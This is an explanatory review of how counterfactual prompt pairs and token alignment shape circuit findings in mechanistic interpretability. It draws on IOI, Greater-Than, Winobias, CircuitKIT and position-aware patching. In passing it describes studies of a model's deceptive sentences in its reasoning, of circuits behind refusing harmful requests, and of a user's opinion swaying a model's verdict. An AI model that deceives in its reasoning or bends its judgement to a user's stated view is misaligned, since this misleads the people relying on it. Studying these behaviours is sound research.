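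Besides differing in alignment, the tasks seem to differ in how easy they are to disrupt in general. Under resample ablation, random circuits also have a loss about three times as high on IOI as on Greater-Than. Dividing by the random-circuit loss partly corrects for this but leaves a large gap. The optimized circuit's resample loss is 27 per cent of the random-circuit loss on IOI and 2.7 per cent on Greater-Than.

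The tasks also differ in how wrong a random prompt's answer is. An IOI prompt has one right name, and a random draw usually involves other people, so its activations push the model towards a wrong answer. On Greater-Than, different start years share right endings. Every ending that is right for 1889 is also right for 1547, and any two start years in the dataset share at least the ending 99. Hanna and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small spreads its probability over many valid years, so changing the start year often leaves much of the prediction intact.

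The IOI counterpart that Li and Janson print also points to a wrong name, David, but it keeps the template, and the loss under counterfactual ablation is only 0.191. A rival answer alone therefore probably doesn't explain a loss of 1.779. But this counterpart also preserves the position of the repeated name, on which GPT-2 small relies heavily. A random draw may change that position, because the IOI dataset contains prompts with the two names in either order, as Haklay and colleagues describe.

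A cleaner test would compare random IOI draws from the same template and name order with draws from other templates. Li and Janson do not report this test. Their comparison is consistent with misalignment inflating Δ, but it does not measure by how much. The effect is also smaller when components are ablated one at a time. On IOI, the average Δ across attention heads and MLP blocks was 0.056 for resample ablation, about twice the figure for counterfactual ablation.

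### Prompts that resist alignment

Researchers designed the IOI and Greater-Than tasks so that changing a few tokens would be enough to make a neutral counterpart. Li and Janson describe three subtasks for which such a change may be impossible to find. They offer these as illustrations and report no measurements on them.

One is the study of modifiers, such as adjectives and adverbs, where the natural counterpart is the same sentence without the modifier. Their example compares "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word moves everything after it one place to the right:

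| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Paris | is | a | city | in | the | country | of | |
| π(x) | Paris | is | not | a | city | in | the | country | of |

From position 4 onwards, each token of x receives the activation of the token before it, so "city" receives that of "a" and "in" receives that of "city". The worst mismatch is at position 8, where the model predicts the name of a country but receives the activation from "country" in the other prompt, where it was predicting "of". Any component that helps choose the next word will therefore appear important, whether or not it has anything to do with negation. The counterpart's activation at position 9, which would reflect how "not" affects the final prediction, is never used, because x has no position 9.

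The researcher could keep the prompts aligned by replacing "not" with another single-token modifier, such as "also". But the experiment would then compare two modifiers, when the aim was to compare a modifier with none.

Another problem arises when a study is about order. "Make a left turn, then walk forward one block" and "Walk forward one block, then make a left turn" lead to different places. Suppose each is followed by a period and "Your position is now", and each word and punctuation mark is one token. Both prompts then have 15 tokens, but only the comma, "then" and the last five tokens match. Each instruction is four tokens long, and swapping the two changes all eight positions they occupy. Wang and colleagues could reverse the order of two names in an IOI prompt by changing only two positions, because each name was a single token.

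Misspellings cause larger shifts. In the third example, the original is "The correct spelling of the word umpire is", and the counterpart misspells three of the words as "spleling", "teh" and "upmire". A tokenizer usually has a single token for a common word but splits an unfamiliar string into pieces. In Li and Janson's illustration, "spleling" becomes "sp", "le" and "ling", "teh" becomes "te" and "h", and "upmire" becomes "up" and "mire". This lengthens the prompt from eight tokens to twelve, with a shift of two places after the first misspelling, three after the second and four after the third. The final "is" of the original prompt, where the model should start to spell "umpire", therefore receives the activation of the "h" in "teh".

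Counting the matching tokens in all these example pairs gives a rough measure of how well each one is aligned:

| Pair | Same length? | Positions with the same token |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, start year changed to end in 01 | yes | 9 of 10 |
| IOI, new names in the same pattern | yes | 13 of 16 |
| Greater-Than, random draw | yes | 6 of 10 |
| Directions in swapped order | yes | 7 of 15 |
| "Not" added | no | 2 of 8 |
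| Three words misspelled | no | 2 of 8 |
| IOI, random draw from another template | only with padding | 1 of 16 |

Token parallelism therefore requires more than equal length. The two sets of directions are equally long, but more than half their tokens differ. Activations can also differ where the tokens match. For example, "then" follows "turn," in one prompt and "block," in the other, so a head that attends to the preceding words will give different outputs there.

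### The same prompts under another tokenizer

Each model has its own tokenizer, so a pair that lines up in one model may not line up in another. Hanna and colleagues had to fit the Greater-Than dataset to GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits most years into two pairs of digits but stores frequent ones whole. They excluded the frequent years, which include multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century, because split versions such as "17" followed by "00" would never appear in the model's training data. They also dropped the first and last remaining year of each century so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong ending. This left 768 usable start years between 1000 and 1899.

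These prompts work for GPT-2 but not for every model. Haklay and colleagues report that GPT-2 small completes 100 per cent of them with a valid year, while Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, completes none. Llama-3-8B can handle other artificial prompts, and gets 72 to 73 per cent of the IOI prompts right. Haklay and colleagues attribute the failure to its tokenizer, which splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. When a prompt ends in "17", the model generates whitespace, presumably because another two-digit number never followed at that point in its training data.

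GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1889 into "18" and "89", so changing the year to 1801 in the counterpart prompt replaces one token. Llama-3-8B's tokenizer splits 1889 into "188" and "9", and 1801 into "180" and "1", so the same edit replaces two. If the start year is 1741, the edit replaces only the first Llama token, "174". The prompts stay the same length, but with the Llama tokenizer the number and position of the changed tokens depend on the start year.

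A researcher could rewrite the task for Llama-3-8B by ending the prompt before the second year. But for a war that began in 1741, a three-digit token does not always settle whether the answer is valid. After "174", the end year could still be 1740, which is too early, or 1745, which is valid. Hanna and colleagues recommend choosing a task that fits into a single next-token prediction, and the rewritten task would not.

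Names and nouns must also match in token length. Haklay and colleagues found that the Greater-Than prompts were fully aligned only because every noun in the dataset has the same token length in their models. If "war" in one prompt became "Black Plague" in another, every later token would shift position. To handle such cases, they group tokens into labelled spans, which they call schemas.

### Checks before a circuit search

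Some software now tests for alignment automatically. In Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the subject is CircuitKIT, a library released in July 2026. A user supplies a table of examples and templates for the original and counterpart prompts, and the library fills in the templates row by row. Several of its search methods then use edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that scores the connection from component u to component v as

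$$s(u\to v)=(x_u-x_u')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

$x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the activations of u on the two prompts. The derivative measures how strongly the task metric $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in the input to v. The library subtracts the activations position by position, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens, and the answer must come at the same position. If the lengths match but the tokens do not line up, the subtraction still produces a score, and the misalignment cannot be detected from it.

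CircuitKIT offers three settings for pairs of unequal length. The default, "filter", drops them. The "pad_question" setting inserts neutral tokens into the question part of the counterpart, and "none" leaves the pairs unchanged. Seth and colleagues prefer filtering because it keeps misaligned pairs from adding spurious signal to the scores.

Filtering shrinks the sample. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Seth and colleagues started with 334 rows, each containing a harmful request, a benign one and the yes-or-no answers. The filter dropped 69 rows, about a fifth, and kept 265. A search method that needed no counterpart could use all 334. Unrelated requests would match in length much less often, so most of the pairs were probably similar to begin with. The filter would probably drop a much larger share of ordinary text.

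The remaining rows may also be unrepresentative. Rare words, unusual names and misspellings tend to split into several tokens, so the filter is more likely to remove rows that contain them. The finding then applies mainly to prompts with common words. Because tokenizers differ, the filter can keep different rows for different models. A difference between two models' circuits could then come partly from the examples, unless the researcher compares the models only on rows that pass the filter for both.

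The same restriction limits which kinds of robustness a study can test. In the refusal test, Seth and colleagues altered the prompts to see whether the circuit's score would change. It did not change under paraphrase, and it fell by only about 5 per cent when they swapped the roles of the people or things in a sentence. But the library rejected variants that changed the prompt's length, such as those with an irrelevant sentence added, so the results don't show whether the circuit still works on longer requests.

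Padding keeps more rows, but the alignment depends on where the filler goes. Suppose the original is "Paris is not a city in the country of" and the counterpart is the same sentence without "not". Putting a filler token right after "is" leaves only position 3 different. If the filler comes just before the final "of", the last position matches, but six of the nine positions differ. Padding to a boundary marker, as CircuitKIT does, guarantees only that the text after the marker lines up.

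Filler can also affect the model directly, because attention heads can attend to it like any other token. Padding at the start of a prompt, as in Li and Janson's resampling experiments, also shifts every real word to a later position, and GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that depends on its position. A padded counterpart may therefore differ from the original in ways unrelated to the missing information. Running the full model on the padded prompt can at least show whether its predictions have become strange.

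CircuitKIT can grade a dataset against a chosen model before the search begins. It runs eight core checks, including whether the prompts in each pair have equal token counts, whether the answer is a single token, and whether the model answers correctly often enough. Other checks look for duplicate pairs, unbalanced answers, and too small a difference between the model's scores for the competing answers. The library then gives a green, yellow or red verdict and suggests fixes. Red means the dataset is unsuitable, and yellow means the results may be noisy.

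The length check should catch the added "not" and the misspelled words, but it would miss the swapped directions. Detecting those requires a direct count of matching tokens. The accuracy check should catch a failure like Llama-3-8B's on Greater-Than.

A good circuit score is no substitute for these checks. Seth and colleagues ran Greater-Than on six model families, changing only the name of the model, and obtained patching scores of at least 0.95 in all of them. One of the models was Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller relative of the model that failed in Haklay and colleagues' test. The score is

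$$F=\frac{y_{\text{circuit}}-y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}}-y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where each y is the value of the task metric: for the full model on the original prompts, for the full model on the counterparts, or for the circuit with counterpart activations everywhere else. If the full model scores 0.03 on the original prompts and 0.01 on the counterparts, a circuit that also scores 0.03 gets a perfect F of 1. A high F can therefore occur even when the model gives almost no probability to any valid year.

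## Handling prompts of different length or order

Token positions can fail to match in two ways. A prompt may not line up with its counterpart, so that a position in x receives the activation of an unrelated word from π(x). The prompts in a dataset may also not line up with one another, so that an average over "position 8" mixes words with different roles.

A prompt can line up with its counterpart but not with other prompts in the dataset. For example, "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and "The Black Plague lasted from the year 1346 to the year 13" each line up with a counterpart whose start year ends in 01. But if "Black" and "Plague" are one token each, everything after the noun comes one place later in the second prompt. The reverse can also happen. "Paris is a city in the country of" doesn't line up with a counterpart that adds "not", but a dataset of such pairs, each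 with a different one-token city, would line up from one example to the next.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied how language models grade text, for example by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. They required the good and bad texts in each pair to have the same number of tokens. Lengths still varied between pairs, so they numbered positions from the end of the prompt, where "Rating:" always appeared.

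Counting from the end aligns the closing question, which has the same wording throughout a task, but it doesn't align the texts before it. When the model compares two sentences, the same position can fall in the first sentence of one example and the second sentence of another. This may do little harm if the important positions are near the end. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 64 to 74 per cent of the total attribution fell on the position where the model makes its prediction.

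### What a search loses by ignoring positions

To avoid aligning examples, many automatic circuit searches add up each connection's score over all positions, then keep or drop the connection everywhere. Haklay and colleagues point out that this causes two errors. If a connection scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, its total is only 5, so the search may discard it. A connection with a small effect at every position can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

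They tested for both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked connections by absolute scores, then by sums in which positive and negative scores at different positions could cancel. To measure overestimation, they compared the sum of a connection's absolute scores with its largest score at any one position. As a control, they applied the same ranking rule to different subsets of the data.

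| Top-ranked connections compared | Lists differ through cancellation | Control | Lists differ through overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the top 1 per cent of connections therefore depends on how the search treats positions.

Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every connection a separate score at every position. For connections within one position, it uses the same approximation as ordinary edge attribution patching. Attention heads also carry information between positions, and PEAP scores these connections too. It recomputes a head's output at position t after replacing a single vector with its counterpart value. This can be the value or key vector at an earlier position, or the query vector at t. The score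 is

$$g(e)=\big(z^{*}_{h_t}-z_{h_t}\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{z_{h_t}}M(x)$$

where $z_{h_t}$ is the head's ordinary output, $z^{*}_{h_t}$ is the recomputed output, and M is the task metric. Replacing one vector at a time separates what a head copies from how it decides where to look.

Treating each token position separately makes the search much larger. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections when positions are ignored, but an average of about 593,000 on one set of IOI prompts when they are included. For Llama-3-8B, the figure is about 25.7 million.

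### Schemas

PEAP scores can be averaged directly across Greater-Than prompts, which all have the same length and structure. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues first divide each prompt into a fixed sequence of labelled spans, called a schema, and treat all the tokens in a span as one position. Wang and colleagues had already identified five single-token roles that all their IOI templates share, but a schema covers the whole prompt and allows several tokens per role.

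The score of a connection e between two spans is

$$\text{score}(e)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{c\,\in\,C_i(e)} g(c)\Big)$$

Here N is the number of prompts, and $C_i(e)$ is the set of token-level connections in prompt i that join the same two components at positions inside those spans. The inner sum adds their PEAP scores g(c), and the outer sum averages the totals over the prompts.

For example, suppose an attention head at the final position reads from several earlier tokens, with these invented scores:

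| Span | "war" prompt | "Black Plague" prompt | Schema score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First two digits of the start year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Last two digits of the start year | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "to" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schema correctly shows that the head mainly reads the last two digits. Averaging by raw position would obscure this by making one strong connection look like two weaker ones. Position 8 holds "41" in the first prompt but "13" in the second, so the average is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Position 9 holds "to" in the first and "46" in the second, so the average is (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35.

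Because the scores keep their signs, they can still cancel within a span. If "Black" scored 0.3 and "Plague" −0.3, the second prompt would add nothing to the noun's score. Cancellation is more likely in wide spans, so the choice of spans can affect which connections the search finds.

To test the finished circuit on a prompt, Haklay and colleagues convert each selected connection back into all the token-level connections between its two spans. The circuit's size therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and they report the average size.

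### Using a language model to write the schema

Writing schemas by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) write them. Claude proposed a schema for each of three groups of five prompts, then merged the proposals into one. It then tried to apply the merged schema to all 15 prompts, with up to three attempts at each and feedback on its errors. If it failed on a fifth or more of the prompts, the process started again. Once a schema passed, Claude applied it to the rest of the dataset one prompt at a time.

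A schema that makes sense to a reader may not suit the model under study. In a second version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens to which the task metric was most sensitive. On Greater-Than, the mask led Claude to separate the first two digits of the start year from the last two, as the human-written schema did, instead of putting all four in one span.

Haklay and colleagues call an application of a schema valid if the spans are in the right order and every token belongs to exactly one span. Correctness is the share of spans that match a human's application of the same schema. Across tasks and models, validity ranged from 92.4 to 100 per cent and correctness from 81.5 to 100 per cent.

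These figures are for one run selected from three in each setting. Of all 42 runs, 14 fell below the study's 90 per cent validity requirement, and the worst reached 48.1 per cent. A program can filter out invalid applications, but incorrect ones stay in the data.

### Faithfulness with and without positions

Haklay and colleagues mainly measured "hard" faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same token. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary circuits and were about as faithful. Some of this reduction comes from how they count connections, since a circuit that ignores positions must include each of its connections at every position.

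Schemas also gave smaller circuits for the same faithfulness on two other tasks: IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and Winobias (matching a pronoun to one of two professions), in Llama-3-8B. The schemas Claude wrote with the mask did about as well as the human-written ones.

For the Winobias circuits, Haklay and colleagues used only prompts on which Llama-3-8B gives the wrong answer because of a gender stereotype. Small circuits often gave the right answer instead, so they did not reproduce the behaviour they were meant to explain. The biased answer became dominant as the circuits grew. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers at once.

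None of these experiments paired a prompt with a counterpart of a different length. The Winobias experiments used mean ablation, and the IOI and Greater-Than counterparts matched their originals in structure.

### What a schema cannot align

A schema requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. This rules out a single detailed schema for IOI, because the name that is the right answer comes first in some prompts and second in others. Haklay and colleagues treated the two orders as separate datasets. Putting both names in one span would have kept the prompts together but mixed the signals from the two names. They split Winobias, which also varies the order of the right and wrong professions, into eight datasets.

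A schema also doesn't supply an aligned counterpart activation. If π(x) replaces "war" with "Black Plague", the noun span has one activation vector in x and two in π(x). The schema assigns all three to the noun, but it doesn't determine which of the two vectors should replace the one for "war". The subtraction in PEAP has the same problem, so Feldhus and colleagues still needed pairs of equal length.

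Even those equal-length pairs probably did not all line up token by token. For restaurant and shop reviews, Feldhus and colleagues paired five-star reviews with one-star reviews, and the two are unlikely to share many words at the same positions.

### Matching only part of a pair

Many researchers avoid edits that change a prompt's length. The patching experiments in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) cover replaced and misspelled words but leave out dropped words and added distractors because these change the number of tokens. The same concern can influence the choice of model. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues chose a model that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, partly because a reasoning block would shift the token positions.

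If the only change is an inserted block of text, the researcher can correct for the shift in position. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) studies learned prefixes, strings of vectors that push a model towards a different answer on a logic problem. A prefix of length m moves every token of the prompt forward by m places, so the experiments match position i in the ordinary run with position i + m in the prefixed run. The same correction would work for "Paris is not a city in the country of". The researcher would match each token after "not" with the same token one place earlier in the original, including the final "of", where the model predicts the country.

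The inserted tokens have no counterpart in the ordinary prompt, so they keep their activations. In one group of 24 cases on a Gemma model, copying activations from the ordinary run into the prefixed run at all the original prompt tokens undid about 79 per cent of the change in the answer's score. Copying them at the answer position alone undid about 1 per cent, and copying them at the tokens of the logic problem undid almost nothing. The prefix's effect therefore seems to pass through many positions, or through other parts of the prompt, such as the instructions. Patching all the prompt tokens can interrupt the effect, but it doesn't identify which token carries it.

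For prompts that differ in more than one place, researchers can limit patching to positions where both contain a token with the same role. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reasoning to Answer* with models that reason before they answer. Their prompt pairs use questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?", with "hexagon" replacing "pentagon" in the counterpart. The model writes different reasoning for each question, so the two texts differ in length and most of their tokens don't match.

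Zhang and colleagues gave both reasoning texts the same form of concluding phrase, and did the same for both answers. They then padded the start of each segment until the lengths matched, and patched only the concluding phrase of the reasoning and a few tokens at the end of the answer. In the example they show, copying the activation at the token that states the result moved the output up to about halfway from one answer to the other.

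This method loses many examples. Of 200 question pairs, 103 had single-token answers under all three models' tokenizers. After the models wrote their responses within the length limit, 22 to 67 pairs remained, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues also discarded some pairs after alignment because padding can change the model's answer. The finding concerns a conclusion in standard wording and does not establish what the earlier reasoning contributes.

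Prompts that contain the same instructions in a different order allow a similar test. "Make a left turn, then walk forward one block" and its reversed version can both end with "Your position is now". A researcher could patch only those shared final words, by which point the model has read both instructions. This could find components that carry the result to the prediction, but not those that work out the order at earlier positions.

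Some studies match tokens by order alone. *The Point of No Return* (2026) compares a deceptive sentence in a model's reasoning with an honest continuation from the same point. It replaces the activation at each deceptive token with the activation at the honest token in the same position. If the honest text is too short, the method adds more honest sentences so that every position receives a value. However, a verb may receive the activation of a noun, so an effect could come partly from this mismatch and partly from the change from deception to honesty.

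### Fixing the response

Another way to get matching positions is to append the same response to both prompts. In *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025), the model processes the same response once with an instruction in the prompt and once without. The prompts differ in length, but each token of the response has an exact match in the other run.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to study how a user's opinion influences a model. The model reads a post about an ethical conflict and judges whether its author is in the wrong. One version of the prompt adds "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." Deleting this sentence gives a natural neutral counterpart, but the two prompts then differ in length, so ordinary position-by-position patching cannot handle them.

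The experiment has four steps.

1. Generate one response to each version of the prompt.
2. Run the model on each response under both versions, and record the probabilities it gives to the next token at every position in the response.
3. Choose some positions, replace their activations with those from the other version, and let the run continue.
4. Measure how far the predictions have moved towards those under the other version.

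The measure in the last step is the KL recovery,

$$R=1-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{other}}\,\|\,p_{\text{patched}}\big)}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{other}}\,\|\,p_{\text{original}}\big)}$$

where the bars denote averages over response positions and examples. R is 0 if patching brings the predictions no closer to those under the other version, and 1 if it reproduces them fully.

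Im and colleagues looked for promising positions by training a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer so that the model's predictions resemble those under the other prompt. The network learns from predictions alone, so the prompts don't need matching tokens. Its most important edits were often at the closing question, "Is the author in the wrong?" with its answer instructions, and at filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. They then patched these positions in the original model, without the trained network. The question comes after the user's opinion and is the same in both versions, so its tokens can also be matched.

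| | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the opinion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the opinion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Responses found to mention the opinion, of 500 | 4 | 113 |
| KL recovery, more effective set alone | 11.4% (filler) | 11.3% (question) |
| KL recovery, both sets | 16.2% | 19.3% |

Patching the selected positions recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the difference as patching the same number of random tokens, so the effect does not come merely from replacing that many activations. But more than 80 per cent of the difference remained even after patching both sets. The model could still read the opinion itself, and most of the other response tokens kept their original activations.

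Choosing tokens by type also solves the problem of averaging over examples. Line breaks occur at different positions in different responses, but Im and colleagues could patch all of them and compare the total effect.

However, fixing the response narrows what the experiment measures. Suppose the user's opinion leads the model to write early on that the author was rude, and this makes a guilty verdict more likely. In the experiment, the word "rude" stays in the response under both prompts, so the comparison misses any influence the opinion has through that word. KL recovery describes how the opinion affects each next token given the text so far, which may be only part of its effect on the final verdict. Im and colleagues also tested only one opinion on one dataset, so other edits may act through different positions.

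## How the choice of counterfactual shapes the finding

Two prompts can line up token by token and still be the wrong pair for the question. Li and Janson call the method subjective mainly for this reason. Each subtask needs its own counterfactual map π, and because Δ can be computed for any π, nothing in the procedure shows whether a given map is the right one. Two researchers studying the same behaviour can each write a sensible counterpart, carry out every step correctly, and still identify different components.

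This happens because a component can only show an effect if its activation differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the point with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. A researcher could build the counterpart by replacing either word, or both, with random words. The table shows whether inserting each part's activation from the counterpart would break the prediction:

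| Counterpart | Embedding of "Nobel" | Embedding of "Peace" | Attention head | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words replaced | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Only "Nobel" replaced | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Only "Peace" replaced | no | yes | no | yes |

A researcher who replaced only "Peace" would conclude that the attention head plays no part, although the circuit cannot work without it. The head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so swapping its output changes nothing. The mistake is obvious here because Heimersheim and Nanda made up the circuit. In a trained model, the researcher sees only a Δ of zero, which could mean that the component does nothing or that it does the same necessary job in both runs.

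### Stereotypes and pronouns in Winobias

One behaviour can have many reasonable maps, as with the Winobias prompts that Haklay and colleagues studied. These prompts test coreference resolution, which means working out what a pronoun refers to. One prompt reads "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The right answer is the doctor, since the person with too many apples is the one giving them away, but the gender stereotype favours the nurse. Haklay and colleagues call this type of prompt Anti-Female because the pronoun is female and the right answer goes against the stereotype.

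Changing the pronoun, the order of the professions, or both gives the other three types. The original dataset also has versions in which a different reason, such as "might like them", makes the recipient the right answer. In the last column below, "nurse" stands for whichever of the two professions is stereotypically female.

| Edit to the Anti-Female prompt | Giver, recipient, pronoun | Right answer | Stereotyped answer | How often Llama-3-8B answers "nurse" |
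|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | doctor, nurse, she | doctor | nurse | 64.8% |
| Pronoun (gives Pro-Male) | doctor, nurse, he | doctor | doctor | 19.3% |
| Professions swapped (gives Pro-Female) | nurse, doctor, she | nurse | nurse | 81.6% |
| Both (gives Anti-Male) | nurse, doctor, he | nurse | doctor | 51.9% |
| Reason (gives another Pro-Female version) | doctor, nurse, she | nurse | nurse | 75.9% |

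If the reason stays the same, the four types form six pairs. Changing the pronoun pairs Anti-Female with Pro-Male and Anti-Male with Pro-Female. Swapping the professions pairs Anti-Female with Pro-Female and Anti-Male with Pro-Male. Making both changes pairs Anti-Female with Anti-Male and Pro-Female with Pro-Male. Haklay and colleagues don't say which part of the coreference circuit each pairing would isolate, but it is fairly easy to work out from the prompts.

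If only the pronoun changes, the doctor is still the right answer, and every effect must come from the pronoun's gender. This pairing would reveal components that link "she" with nurses, but it would miss components that determine who had too many apples, because they do the same thing in both runs.

If the professions swap places, the pronoun stays the same and the stereotype still favours the nurse. The experiment would find components that track which profession gives, but miss those that track only the pronoun's gender.

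Changing both the professions' names and the pronoun's gender would reveal components that carry either one, but would not show which of the two a component carries. The right answer would still be the person mentioned first and the stereotyped answer the person mentioned second, so the change would not reveal a component that only marks the first person as the referent.

Changing the reason is the most direct way to study how the model uses the sentence's meaning. But "had too many of them" has five words and "might like them" has three, so the words in the two prompts don't line up.

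Some of these edits are less useful because they usually leave the model's answer unchanged. On the prompts that Haklay and colleagues kept, Llama-3-8B wrongly answers "nurse". After the professions swap places, the model still answers "nurse" 81.6 per cent of the time, which is now correct. Activations from such a counterpart would mostly support the model's original answer, so Δ could be small even for components that matter a great deal. Changing the reason has the same problem. Of the four edits, only the pronoun change moves the model to the other profession on most prompts.

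Haklay and colleagues used an average over all four types instead of pairs, so it favours neither gender and neither profession. They still chose what to remove, because they kept prompts where the right answer comes first separate from those where it comes second. If every example in an average has the right answer first, the average retains that fact, and components that supply it will look unimportant.

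### Results under different corruptions

Zhang and Nanda made an early systematic comparison of corruption methods in 2023. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and corrupted the subject of each sentence, either by adding noise to its embeddings or by swapping in another subject. They then restored the clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, in line with an earlier hypothesis that the early and middle MLP layers are mainly responsible for recalling facts. With swapped subjects, the peak was hardly noticeable. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the peak with swapped subjects, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping tokens gave the sharper result.

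Their IOI experiment used 500 prompts in GPT-2 small. They either added noise to the second mention of the repeated name or replaced it with the other name, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, replacing the name detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, and noise detected two. Noise found one of the two main heads that detect duplicate names, while replacement found neither. Every detected head belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but both methods missed much of that circuit.

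Noise also made one helpful head look harmful. On ordinary prompts, this head attends from the second mention of a name to the first, and the noise largely destroyed that pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. The two corruptions also test different things, because replacing the name changes which name is repeated, while strong noise leaves no recognisable repetition.

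In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much a finished circuit's score depends on the test. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that this circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when averaged activations replaced everything outside it.

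Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from individual prompts instead of an average lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position instead of following the positions Wang and colleagues specified. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

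The circuit's score also depended on whether Miller and colleagues averaged across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. Computed prompt by prompt, the scores are 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. In the real data, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model's own logit difference was close to zero.

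In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a connection's importance as a quantity that varies with the prompt and its counterpart. They computed exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

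They also repeated whole circuit searches on altered data and measured how much the circuits overlapped. Their measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Averaged over the tasks and three models, the results were:

| What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Examples redrawn at random from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.561 |
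| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Drawing a new sample of examples changed the circuits most, even though the task and the type of counterpart stayed the same. Much of the disagreement between circuits may therefore come from small or uneven samples.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the method while keeping the data fixed. These are three of their circuits for Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

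| Activations used in the search | How the search combined scores | Connections | Overlap with the first row | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| averages | sum | 28 | 1 | 19% |
| counterparts | sum | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| counterparts | median | 10 | 0.086 | 20% |

They describe the 0.086 as almost a disjoint circuit, but that figure reflects two changes at once, switching from averages to counterparts and using the median. The switch to counterparts reduced the circuit from 28 connections to 16. The overlap of 0.571 is 16/28, so the switch removed 12 connections and added none. Using the median as well left 10 connections, of which only 3 are among the original 28. On subject–verb agreement, switching from averages to counterparts changed just one connection out of 25, so the effect of the ablation method depends heavily on the task.

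These three studies varied noise, ablation values, samples and scoring rules. None compared several hand-written maps with everything else fixed, which would test Li and Janson's complaint most directly. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' IOI experiments, where the heads that detect repetition looked almost irrelevant or crucial depending on whether the inserted activations changed the repeated name or its position.

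### The counterfactual as part of the question

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts defines a task only together with the ablation used. They do not conclude from their results that circuits are meaningless.

Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its correct circuit should be beyond dispute. At each position in a string, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, only for the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this activation with one from another prompt has no effect, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, so the connection must be kept.

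Because the reference circuit for this model included the connection, search methods based on copied activations looked inaccurate. Miller and colleagues adjusted the reference to match ablation with copied activations, and changed two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Both versions of the circuit are correct, but they differ in whether the task includes working out the positions or takes them as given.

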